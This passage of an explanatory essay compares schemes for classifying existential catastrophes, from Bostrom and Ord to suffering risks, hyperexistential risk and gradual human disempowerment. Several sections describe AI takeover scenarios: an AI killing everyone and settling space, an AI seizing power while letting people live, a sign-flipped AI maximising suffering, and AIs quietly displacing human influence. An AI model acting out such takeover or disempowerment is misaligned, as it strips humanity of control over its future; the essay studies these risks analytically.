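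Subsequent ruination, like ephemeral realization, begins with a good period and ends badly. The two differ in whether the failure was already inevitable when humanity reached maturity. Suppose two civilizations flourish for a million years. One is then destroyed by a war that its original divisions made unavoidable, which is an ephemeral realization. The other is united and stable until hostile aliens arrive and destroy it, which is subsequent ruination. People living in the first half-million years might be unable to tell which history they were in.

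Bostrom thinks subsequent ruination may be unlikely. A disaster on one planet could not kill everyone once there were many self-sustaining colonies, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee most threats. The main danger might come from aliens, or from whoever runs the simulation if we live in one. He says we can ignore this class for practical purposes, because all we can do about it now is help humanity reach maturity in good condition. Its probability still affects the value of reaching maturity safely, which would be roughly halved if half of all well-founded civilizations were ruined before they had achieved much.

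A flawed realization can be hard to recognize early on, because a newly mature civilization controls only one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings. Bostrom estimates that it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. How efficiently it uses those resources later matters most. On this view, a delay of several million years is brief, and a good long-term path matters more than a comfortable start.

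### Translating the old classes into the new ones

Comparing the two sets of definitions gives the following translation.

| 2002 class | Nearest 2013 class | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Inexact: extinction can now be slow, but it has to come before maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Close: but if posthumans stop short of maturity, they have stagnated without a crunch |
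| Shriek | Flawed realization, usually unconsummated | Inexact: a posthuman tyranny that never reaches maturity is a stagnation |
| Shriek caused only by an eighty-year delay | None | No match: the delay doesn't stop humanity from reaching maturity with good prospects |
| Whimper caused by evolution or a race for the stars | Flawed realization, usually ephemeral | Inexact: it is subsequent ruination if the decline was avoidable at first, and stagnation if it prevents maturity |
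| Whimper caused by alien conquest | Subsequent ruination | Close: if humanity was already mature and had good prospects |

The new scheme covers some cases that the old one left out. For example, a slow fall in the birth rate that ended with the last person's death is plainly human extinction in the 2013 sense. But the classes no longer separate sudden disasters from slow ones, a distinction that matters to anyone deciding when to intervene.

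### An AI that kills everyone and keeps going

Suppose an AI kills every human and then spreads through space, building whatever its goals require. The 2002 definitions left it unclear whether this would be a bang or a shriek.

The 2013 definitions give a more definite answer. "Humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, and Bostrom suggests that "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. An AI that can settle other star systems presumably qualifies, so humanity in this broad sense has survived. A footnote adds that a civilization of superintelligent machines would already be technologically mature if it could rapidly invent the relevant technologies. Humanity has therefore reached technological maturity, and the remaining question is whether it did so well or badly.

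If machines kill all eight billion people, feel nothing and build nothing of value, the result is still an unconsummated realization. Though perverse-sounding, this fits Bostrom's own example of unconscious machines replacing biological minds, which he lists under flawed realization rather than human extinction.

Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Bostrom considers whether a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we die out, and describes it as filling the place of "an extinct humanity". Such a species would also be intelligent life from Earth, so he seems to require some continuity with us for something to count as humanity. It is unclear whether a machine that humans built, and that then killed them, would have enough continuity.

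On the literal reading, the classification depends on what happens after the killing. If the AI breaks down soon afterwards, the case is human extinction. If the AI survives but can never develop further, the case is permanent stagnation. If it creates a civilization of conscious minds whose lives go extremely well, there may have been no existential catastrophe. One can accept this classification and still think the killing was a monstrous crime, since Bostrom says preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral aim.

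The choice of class has practical consequences. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a rule of maximizing the chance that civilization of human origin survives. This rule would not lead anyone to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because an AI takeover could kill every human without ending that civilization. For someone concerned with civilization of human origin, the reason to prevent a takeover is that the surviving machines might do nothing worthwhile, while someone who cares specifically about human beings has the simpler reason that a takeover could kill them all.

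### Which classes depend on values?

We can tell from the facts alone whether humanity has died out or stopped short of maturity, but identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination also requires a value judgment, because we have to decide whether a future is dismal or its prospects are good. Bostrom compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. We can tell without any value judgment that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy, but deciding whether some other things are democracies requires taking a moral position.

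Nearly everyone would agree that humanity had failed if a small population lived miserably in a ruined ecosystem while powerful technology went unused. Other such judgments are contentious. Bostrom notes that if helping suffering wild animals is important, then a mature civilization that never helped them might be a flawed realization, even if its own citizens were happy.

The factual classes also depend on values, though less obviously. We can establish that a society has permanently stagnated without judging it, but this alone doesn't show that something terrible has happened. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, raise concerns that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative. Stagnation illustrates this difficulty, because the general definition in the 2013 paper refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, while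 the definition of stagnation mentions only technology.

Bostrom argues that mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, so losing it is, on the face of it, an enormous loss. He accepts that technology could also be used to create misery on the same scale, in which case stagnation would be fortunate. In his terminology, an existential catastrophe need not be bad overall, and could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

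### How much could be lost?

The case for treating stagnation as a disaster relies on estimates of how large the future could be. Bostrom gives three, each based on different assumptions.

| Future | Size | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who stay on Earth | 10^16 lives | A billion people at a time for a billion years |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | 10^34 years of life | One star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years |
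| Simulated human minds | 10^54 years of experience | A star can power 10^42 computer operations a second, a human brain performs 10^17, and stars last five billion years on average |

The estimate of 10^34 years of life for biological humans would require about 10^16 habitable planets, if each supports 10^18 years, as the Earth does in the first estimate. At one habitable planet for every thousand stars, about 10^19 stars would have to be within reach.

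For simulated minds, we divide the computing power of one star by that of one brain:

10^42 / 10^17 = 10^25

Each star could therefore run 10^25 minds at the speed of a human brain. Over five billion years, those minds would have 5 × 10^34 years of experience, more than the estimate for all biological humans in the reachable universe. About 2 × 10^19 stars would give the total of 10^54 years.

Bostrom presents the two larger numbers as lower bounds, though he admits that some of the inputs are debatable. If habitable planets were a thousand times rarer, the biological estimate would fall to 10^31, still a huge number. The estimate for simulated minds assumes that a computer imitating a brain would have experiences, which astronomy can't test. If it would not, the correct number is zero, and filling the universe with such computers would produce the rich, uninhabited future that he regards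 as a failure.

If we add up the value of lives, then even on the smallest estimate of 10^16 lives, reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives on average. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that avoiding existential catastrophe should come first, is based on this kind of calculation.

He considers stagnation comparable to extinction in seriousness because of the same arithmetic. A society that stays on Earth for a billion years has 10^18 years of life, one part in 10^16 of what biological humans could have had across the universe. If value is proportional to years of life, that society misses almost all the value it could have had, however good those years are.

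Ordinary moral intuitions don't follow this arithmetic. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people. It suggests that trading this utopia for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future wouldn't seem worthwhile, however good that future was. Someone who simply added up lives should accept the trade if the better future were large enough. The utopia isn't stagnant, because its technology keeps advancing, but the example suggests that most people don't think a good world becomes nearly worthless because a vastly larger one was possible.

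### Does the scheme assume that we should become posthuman?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, which they later published as a chapter in a 2024 book, argue that the leading definitions of existential risk build in a contested moral ideal. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism, which sees value in exploring forms of life beyond the human.
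- Total utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize the total amount of well-being.
- Strong longtermism, which in some situations tells us to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very long-run future.

Cremer and Kemp's main example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's scheme, this counts as permanent stagnation, which is on the same list of existential catastrophes as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this counterintuitive. They also cite Bostrom's suggestion that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe, and conclude that he wants to preserve humans mainly so that they can give rise to something more valuable.

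Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, and only some of them are total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp worry that a small and unusual group could shape policies that affect everyone, though they acknowledge that none of this shows the beliefs are false.

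Cremer and Kemp overstate what Bostrom requires when they say he counts anything short of "the full exploration of possible options and the full exploitation of available matter" as failure. In his scheme, a civilization can be mature without using its technology, and a realization is flawed only if it irreversibly loses most of the possible value.

Two societies of ten billion people could both be healthy, peaceful and equal, and live equally simple lives, yet be classified differently under the 2013 scheme. The first could quickly develop any technology it wanted, but each generation decides against it. The scheme counts this society as technologically mature. Someone who adds up lives may think it is wasting its opportunities, but this is not yet an existential catastrophe, because the next generation could choose differently. The second society has permanently lost the ability to advance,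 so it has stagnated. The objection therefore succeeds only for people who are content with a modest life but could not choose otherwise.

Bostrom offers reasons for concern that don't depend on utilitarianism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the development of cultural traditions and the lives of our grandchildren. Extinction would end all of this, while a permanent plateau would restrict the search for knowledge but leave people free to raise children, make art and improve their institutions. Adams's view therefore gives a strong reason to prevent extinction and a weaker one to prevent stagnation. This supports Cremer and Kemp's reply that other moral theories may condemn extinction without sharing the longtermist view of what else counts as a disaster.

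### The argument from keeping options open

Bostrom has a better defence that doesn't require us to know what the ideal future is. Our present understanding of value may be confused, and we may be unable to imagine the best outcomes. If so, we have reason to preserve humanity's ability to find out what is valuable and to act on it. Economists call this kind of benefit "option value", the value of keeping a choice open when we don't yet know whether we will use it.

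He thinks humanity needs four things to make good use of that choice: more wisdom and knowledge, better coordination, more advanced technology, and values that have not been corrupted. An existential catastrophe would prevent humanity from ever having all four.

The argument applies to the contented society because its people might be wrong to think that a simple life on Earth is as good as life can be. If a later generation discovered that they were wrong, it would be unable to act on the discovery. We can regard this as a real loss without being transhumanists, as long as we aren't certain that transhumanists are mistaken.

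This answers the charge that only a committed transhumanist could object to permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction. The contented society keeps most of what matters on many moral views, while extinction leaves nothing. The two losses are comparable only if we give great weight to the possibility that the missing 10^34 years of life matter in proportion to their number. Cremer and Kemp observe that common methods of dealing with moral uncertainty tend to give it that weight, because total utilitarianism outweighs other theories once the assumed future population is large enough. An argument based on doubt about our values can therefore end up relying almost completely on one theory.

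Pursuing technological maturity can also close off options. Bostrom warns that some technologies might be fatal to a civilization that gained them before it had enough insight and coordination. For example, a discovery might allow almost anyone to cause mass destruction, with no effective defence. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which can't stay where it is and needs enough thrust to reach space safely. The comparison is an argument against freezing the present world, with its nuclear weapons and other dangers. It is a weaker argument against the society that Cremer and Kemp describe, which by assumption has already found a way of life that lasts a billion years.

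Open options are also valuable only if future people use them well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the proposal that we should prevent extinction now and leave the moral questions to our descendants. It argues that most bad outcomes will already have been avoided if the future belongs to thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course, while people who don't care won't use their options well. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection by including wisdom and uncorrupted values among his conditions, but he defines stagnation only in terms of technology.

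Cremer and Kemp also object, mainly to Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. They argue that we can't keep every future open, because we also want to rule out dystopias, which requires first deciding which futures are dystopian. They concede that almost nobody would want certain futures. Beyond those cases, a policy of keeping options open can involve an unstated moral choice. Slowing technology down threatens the options of someone who hopes to overcome human biology, while speeding it up threatens those of someone who fears what it will do.

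For this reason they recommend studying extinction risk separately from the question of which societies are good. This would also make estimates easier to interpret. They complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although he counts other outcomes too.

The argument from option value would support a somewhat different class of catastrophes from the one Bostrom defined. If what makes them so bad is that humanity can never again change course, the level of technology matters only because it limits what people can choose. A society with modest technology would have lost some important options, but it would keep many others if it could still argue, learn and reform itself. A civilization with the most advanced technology possible could have lost nearly all its options if its founders had fixed its values forever.

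## What do classes for dystopia, suffering and disempowerment add?

A society can lose the ability to change course at any level of technology. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization stuck in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

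Ord described two survivable catastrophes in an interview with Andy Fitch on the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. In one, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild, and people live as foragers forever. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the planet and enslaves people in "a world in chains".

Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, both of these worlds would be permanent stagnation if neither reached technological maturity. But the foragers might be free and the slaves might live in modern cities, and Ord puts the two worlds in different classes. He also groups some cases that Bostrom separates. For example, Ord counts a permanent world dictatorship as a dystopia, while Bostrom has three classes for it. It is permanent stagnation if humanity never reaches technological maturity, flawed realization if humanity reaches maturity under the dictatorship,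 and subsequent ruination if the dictatorship arises after maturity and ruins good prospects.

Ord's classes give a simpler answer when an AI kills everyone and then settles the galaxy, but only if "humanity" means humans alone. In that sense, this is extinction, whatever the AI builds. But it would also be extinction if everyone willingly turned themselves into something better. To avoid calling that extinction, we need the broad sense of "humanity", and then we again have to decide whether it includes the AI.

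### Who wants the dystopia?

Ord divides dystopias into three types by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on dystopia, the types are undesired (nobody wants it), enforced (some people want it) and desired (most people want it).

Enforced dystopias are the most familiar kind. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes one, and North Korea is arguably a stable example in a single country. These dystopias last because the people who want them can coerce everyone else.

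A dystopia could last even if nobody wanted it. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society with no dictator and two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Every citizen hates this system, but they all enforce it because anyone who stops the shocks or refuses to help with a killing will be killed. If everyone disobeyed on the same day, they would all be free, but nobody can safely go first.

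Ordinary competition can have a similar effect. Each person may gain by taking as much as possible from a shared resource, whatever the others do, until they have used it all up. Bostrom's evolutionary whimpers could work the same way, because anyone who stopped competing would lose to those who carried on.

A desired dystopia lasts because its inhabitants wrongly think it is good. The EA Forum entry gives Bostrom's example of an advanced civilization in which nobody is conscious. Its inhabitants might insist that their lives were worth living, but on many theories of well-being they would be mistaken.

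This example is awkward because it is unclear whether beings without consciousness can want anything. If they can't, nobody wants their world, and it belongs in the same class as the society of electric shocks. The example works better if we ask what people wanted when they handed the world over to machines they wrongly believed were conscious. But then the people who "desired" the dystopia no longer live in it.

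People's consent to a dystopia can also change while daily life stays the same. A regime might conquer the world by force and then teach every child to love it. After a few generations, the enforced dystopia would have become a desired one.

Despite these difficulties, asking who wants a dystopia helps us see how to prevent it in a way that Bostrom's stages don't. Suppose a dictator permanently stops technological progress in one world, while in another nearly everyone believes that progress is a sin. Both worlds have stagnated, but people trying to prevent the dictatorship would want limits on political power, while those trying to prevent the shared mistake would want to protect free debate. In a world trapped by competition, neither measure would be enough without a way to make agreements that bind everyone.

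Consent also affects whether anyone would object. A dictatorship usually has dissidents, and everyone in Alexander's society would complain. But hardly anyone would complain in a desired dystopia, so we can't rely on people's satisfaction to show that nothing has gone wrong. Engineered pleasure raises the same problem, since people might accept it willingly.

Whether a world is a dystopia depends on what we value. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might consider a world a dystopia if it could never improve, even if everyone in it lived like the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering might not regard the unconscious civilization as a catastrophe, because nobody in it suffers.

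### Futures that are worse than nothing

Ord describes dystopias as having little or no value, but a world where most people were in agony would be worse than an empty one. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue for a further category of existential risk to cover such futures.

People often fear two outcomes from superintelligent AI. The AI could kill everyone, or it could cause "value extinction", in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI controls the future and follows values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. Writers on the subject usually assume that both futures would have zero value.

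Sotala and Gloor point out that many people believe some fates are worse than death. In one study they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients said that being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. The patients were mainly judging conditions they had not experienced. Stronger evidence is that some people with terrible conditions choose euthanasia in countries that allow it.

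Bostrom's original grid ended with "terminal" harms, such as death for one person or an existential catastrophe for everyone. Sotala and Gloor add "hellish" harms, such as prolonged torture followed by death, or a "global hellscape". Bostrom's 2013 chart already included the word "hellish", but gave no examples.

The extra category matters because we can't distinguish extinction from worse outcomes if we measure only how much of humanity's potential is lost. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and a future full of torture is worth −300. Extinction and the future of torture both destroy all of humanity's potential, and no outcome can destroy more than that, so they get the same score even though the torture is far worse.

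This can affect what we should do. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Nine-tenths of that probability goes to a good future worth *V*, and one-tenth goes to a terrible future worth −*kV*, where *k* says how bad the terrible future is compared with how good the good one is. The expected benefit is

0.009*V* − 0.001*kV*

The policy is therefore worthwhile only if *k* is less than 9. A classical utilitarian thinks 10^20 miserable lives are about as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. If the populations are the same size, this makes *k* about 1, so the utilitarian would accept the policy. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject it, however small the chance of the terrible future. Because of disagreements like this, Sotala and Gloor recommend looking first for ways to reduce one danger without increasing the other.

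### How much suffering is enough?

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or "s-risk", as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They distinguish three kinds of outcome:

- In an **astronomical suffering outcome**, the total amount of extreme suffering at some time is enormous, though it may affect only a small part of the population.
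- In a **net suffering outcome**, people whose lives are mainly unhappy outnumber those whose lives are mainly happy at some time.
- In a **pan-generational net suffering outcome**, the unhappy outnumber the happy among all the people who will ever live.

An s-risk doesn't have to be an existential risk. In a civilization of 10^20 people, one person in a million could live in torment while everyone else flourished. That would be 10^14 people in torment, more than 12,000 times the number of people alive today, but it would not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because humanity would have achieved nearly everything it could. A net suffering outcome might also be temporary, such as a miserable century followed by a million good years. Only the pan-generational outcome requires that things never improve enough to make up for the suffering.

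Counting happy and unhappy people is a crude way to decide whether a future is worse than nothing. Sotala and Gloor's simplified sum gives each mainly happy life +1 and each mainly unhappy life −1. A world of four billion happy people and six billion mildly unhappy people would score −2 billion, which is worse than an empty world. A world of six billion happy people and four billion people being tortured would score +2 billion. A serious comparison would also have to consider how bad the suffering was.

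Suffering on this scale could occur without anyone intending it. An AI might build huge numbers of worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to control them. Competition could have a similar effect if anxious minds turned out to be more productive than happy ones. Sotala and Gloor compare this to the meat industry, which slaughtered about 68 billion animals in 2012 and keeps many animals in terrible conditions because this is cheap.

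Sotala and Gloor also discuss reasons for optimism. Few people want others to suffer for its own sake, and if growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, the desire for efficiency would help end factory farming. The researcher Carl Shulman adds that advanced civilizations might create minds designed for maximum happiness or maximum suffering. If the two are equally intense, even a weak preference for kindness could make happiness much more common. Sotala and Gloor think s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but they support this by showing how such suffering could arise and don't estimate its probability.

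### Hyperexistential risk

Some AI alignment researchers use the related term "hyperexistential risk". Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* defines it as the risk that an AI will do something worse than "quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips". Paperclips are a standard example of something worthless that an AI with a badly chosen goal might make.

A hyperexistential catastrophe differs slightly from an astronomical amount of suffering. An AI that tortured every living person for a day and then killed them would do something worse than kill them quickly, though the total suffering might not exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. In the civilization where one person in a million lives in torment, the suffering is astronomical, but some people would still prefer that civilization to a universe of paperclips.

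According to Arbital, most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to kill us, while a fate worse than death would require it to pick out something we particularly hate. This could happen by accident if programmers gave an AI an exact description, *V*, of everything people value, and an error reversed the sign. The AI would then maximize −*V* and create the worst world it could. Someone could also threaten to create that world to put pressure on an AI that cared about *V*.

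A possible precaution is to make the AI regard something harmless as even worse, such as a piece of paper with a particular code written on it. An AI with its goals reversed would then fill the universe with these pieces of paper. But an AI working properly might realize that nobody would have any reason to make the paper if its goals didn't mention it, and leave this out of its successor's goals.

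Arbital therefore recommends that early advanced AIs perform limited tasks and contain no full description of human values. Their designers could also give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". An AI built this way would be less likely to mistakenly aim for something worse than death.

A reader commenting on the Arbital article points out as a disadvantage that if this AI ever had to choose between killing everyone and torturing everyone, it wouldn't care which it did, because its designers would have deliberately given it a scale that ends at zero.

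The precaution also works best if an AI would produce terrible outcomes only by aiming at them. Arbital assumes this but presents it partly as a hope. Sotala and Gloor's worker programs are a counterexample, because an AI that knew nothing about human values could still create vast numbers of suffering minds if they were useful, and keeping our worst fears out of its goals would not prevent that.

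### Disempowerment as an outcome

Humans could also lose control of their future without dying out or suffering. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki distinguish this outcome from extinction and irreversible collapse by asking whether any humans are alive, whether they can maintain or rebuild a civilization, and whether they have meaningful influence over its direction.

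People have meaningful influence when they can set important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules that AI systems follow, even if they don't supervise every machine. A parliament could keep its formal authority long after losing this influence.

The loss must also be permanent. Suppose a country lets AI systems run its courts, power grid and central bank. Its people may depend heavily on those systems, but they are not permanently disempowered if they could still replace the systems or take back the work. The Sienickis stress that evidence of dependence, or even of a long period without control, does not show that people could never regain control.

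A world dictatorship is hard to classify under this scheme. If one family used AI to rule forever, some humans would have enormous influence and everyone else would have none. The Sienickis leave open how influence must be shared for humanity to count as having it. Ord would class the dictatorship as an enforced dystopia if life under it had little value.

Disempowerment differs from dystopia because it concerns who is in charge, not how good the result is. This leaves open whether it would still be a catastrophe if the AIs' own future went well. The Sienickis acknowledge that the answer depends partly on whose interests we count and which kinds of influence we think matter.

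A separate class for disempowerment can change estimates of the total risk. If *E* is an existential catastrophe and *C* is an AI-caused disaster on the scale of civilization, then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*)

Suppose someone gives such a disaster a 10% chance, and thinks that one disaster in five would lead to an existential catastrophe. Disasters then add 2 percentage points to the total risk of existential catastrophe. If there is also a 3% chance that humans permanently lose control without any disaster, the total is 5%, and someone who studied only disasters would miss more than half of it.

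The Sienickis also warn that their outcomes can overlap, since extinction would also end human influence. If someone gave extinction a 3% chance, collapse 2% and disempowerment 5%, the chance of at least one of them could be anywhere from 5% to 10%.

### A scale that can't detect disempowerment

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) leave disempowerment out of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report for policymakers from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. Only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction.

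They place the 12 scenarios on two scales, severity and persistence, and divide them into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from the US government's threshold for a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can still contain it.
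- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible. Extinction is the only example.

The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, which Stix and colleagues describe as the point where humanity completely loses control over its future. That description seems to include permanent disempowerment, but they exclude disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method.

Money would be a poor measure of disempowerment. Extinction scores 100 on the scales, which corresponds to about $550 trillion in damage. But if AIs took over every important decision during a long economic boom, there might be no financial damage.

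The persistence scale doesn't capture permanence either. Stix and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how hard it is to interrupt a harm, not how hard it is to recover from it. A short war that permanently ruined the world's farmland might be easy to interrupt but impossible to recover from. Their graph couldn't show this difference anyway, because they use the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence.

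### How people could lose control during a boom

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control while the economy appeared to be doing well. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests largely because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people to make their products and to buy them.

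Machines that did nearly every job better and more cheaply would remove much of that dependence. Companies that insisted on human workers or close human supervision would fall behind those that didn't. Governments might get most of their revenue from AI companies, as some states now get theirs from oil, and would then have less reason to listen to citizens. AI police and soldiers would also remove the possibility of human ones refusing an order.

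Efforts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still afford to live, but they would depend on the government for income, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this would shift the problem from the economy to the state.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in what it produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines can pay more for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

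Relative disempowerment closely fits the Sienickis' class if it is permanent. Absolute disempowerment could also lead to extinction if food became unaffordable. "Gradual disempowerment" therefore refers to a process that could have more than one outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues connect their argument to Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, in which competition slowly destroys what people value. However, in Bostrom's 2002 scheme, a whimper can happen only after humanity has become posthuman. Gradual disempowerment could happen before that, and it would be a crunch if humanity then never became posthuman.

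### Why don't people stop it?

One objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that could reduce it. People interpret new technology, organize against it and fight over it. A widespread belief that AI was about to take control could cause major social conflict before any AI could do so, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make the bank fail by causing customers to withdraw their money.

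Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, arguing that countries that refused to use AI might lose power to those that did, and that governments could use AI to detect and stop protests before they became effective. But this shows only how resistance could fail. Jedlička's examples support a wider range of possibilities, in which societies change direction, split apart or reverse course, though the examples don't show that any of these is likely to prevent a permanent loss of control.

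The dispute affects our estimate of how likely disempowerment is. Disempowerment would deserve its own class even if people nearly always resisted successfully, because we would still need a name for what happened when they failed.

### Routes and outcomes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. In the decisive case, an extremely powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe. In the accumulative case, many smaller AI-related problems weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

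Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative catastrophe takes place in 2040. False information has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Countries are too divided and too busy with their own problems to respond together.

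Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe gradual dangers. In Kasirzadeh's example, civilization collapses suddenly after years of decline, whereas the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit et al. describe requires no collapse, and the economy might keep growing indefinitely.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two under the heading "gradual loss of control". Its definition is close to Kasirzadeh's, with small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. But its example is an economy in which AIs take jobs until people can no longer afford to survive. Someone using the definition to look for warning signs might watch for blackouts and market crashes and miss the steady loss of human income in the example.

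Kasirzadeh's contrast between decisive and accumulative risks also depends partly on the meaning of "decisive". She quotes Ord's description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and associates it with sudden disasters. But Ord also calls the catastrophe the moment at which humanity failed, and that moment could come at the end of a slow process. A dictatorship might tighten its hold over fifty years before humanity lost its last good chance to end it.

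Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without causing an existential catastrophe. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread to others, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Whether a catastrophe is accumulative or sudden, its permanence needs a separate explanation.

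Each outcome could happen quickly or slowly:

| Outcome | Sudden route | Gradual route |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An AI kills everyone to make paperclips | Machines outbid people for land and energy until the last humans starve |
| Unrecoverable collapse | A nuclear war leaves a few foragers who can never rebuild | AI-related problems build up until a cyberattack brings society down for good |
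| A future worse than nothing | An AI with its goals reversed creates the worst world it can | Competition favours anxious minds until hardly any happy ones remain |
| Disempowerment | An AI seizes power but lets people live | Institutions hand over decisions until people can't take them back |

The speed of a catastrophe matters for prevention because people may be able to correct a gradual problem before it becomes permanent. But we can't infer the outcome from the speed, or the cause from the outcome.

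All the classifications have room for extinction, at least as a point of comparison. They differ more over the outcomes that people survive:

| Scheme | Survivors never rebuild | A human dictatorship never ends | The future is worse than nothing | People are prosperous but have no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2002) | Crunch | Crunch or shriek, depending on when it begins | No separate class | No separate class |
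| Bostrom (2013) | Permanent stagnation | Permanent stagnation if humanity never reaches technological maturity; otherwise flawed realization, or subsequent ruination if it ruins good prospects later | "Hellish" in his chart, but without examples | No separate class |
| Ord | Unrecoverable collapse | Unrecoverable dystopia, usually enforced | No separate class | Unrecoverable dystopia, if the future has little value |
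| Sotala and Gloor | Suffering risk, if there is enough suffering | Suffering risk, if there is enough suffering | Net suffering outcome, pan-generational if it is never made up for | Value extinction, if an AI with worthless values is in control |
| Arbital | No separate class | No separate class | Hyperexistential catastrophe, if an AI causes it | No separate class |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Irreversible civilizational collapse | Unclear, because some humans keep their influence | No separate class | Permanent human disempowerment, if they can't regain it |
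| Stix and colleagues | Unclear, because extinction is their only permanent example | Not covered | No separate class | Excluded |

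## How much must be lost, and how permanently, for a catastrophe to be existential?

Most definitions of existential catastrophe require a drastic and permanent loss, but few specify how drastic or how permanent. Ord deliberately leaves the thresholds vague. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he requires only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A 60% loss would meet the first condition but not the second. Convergence Analysis prefers to put "the vast majority" in the definition and to call smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes".

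Extinction clearly counts as an existential catastrophe, but the vagueness makes it hard to say whether the term also covers a dictatorship that might one day fall, or a future in which people live comfortably but can never do anything more. Greaves tests a series of more exact definitions on cases like these.

### From extinction to lost value

The best definition Greaves can find in terms of extinction is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Earth-originating" is better than "on Earth" because it would not be a catastrophe if the Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled happily elsewhere. The word "sentient", which Bostrom's definition omits, matters if an AI that feels nothing kills everyone and survives, because intelligent life from Earth would then continue without being sentient.

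The next candidate definition includes catastrophes that people survive. It counts any event as existential if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

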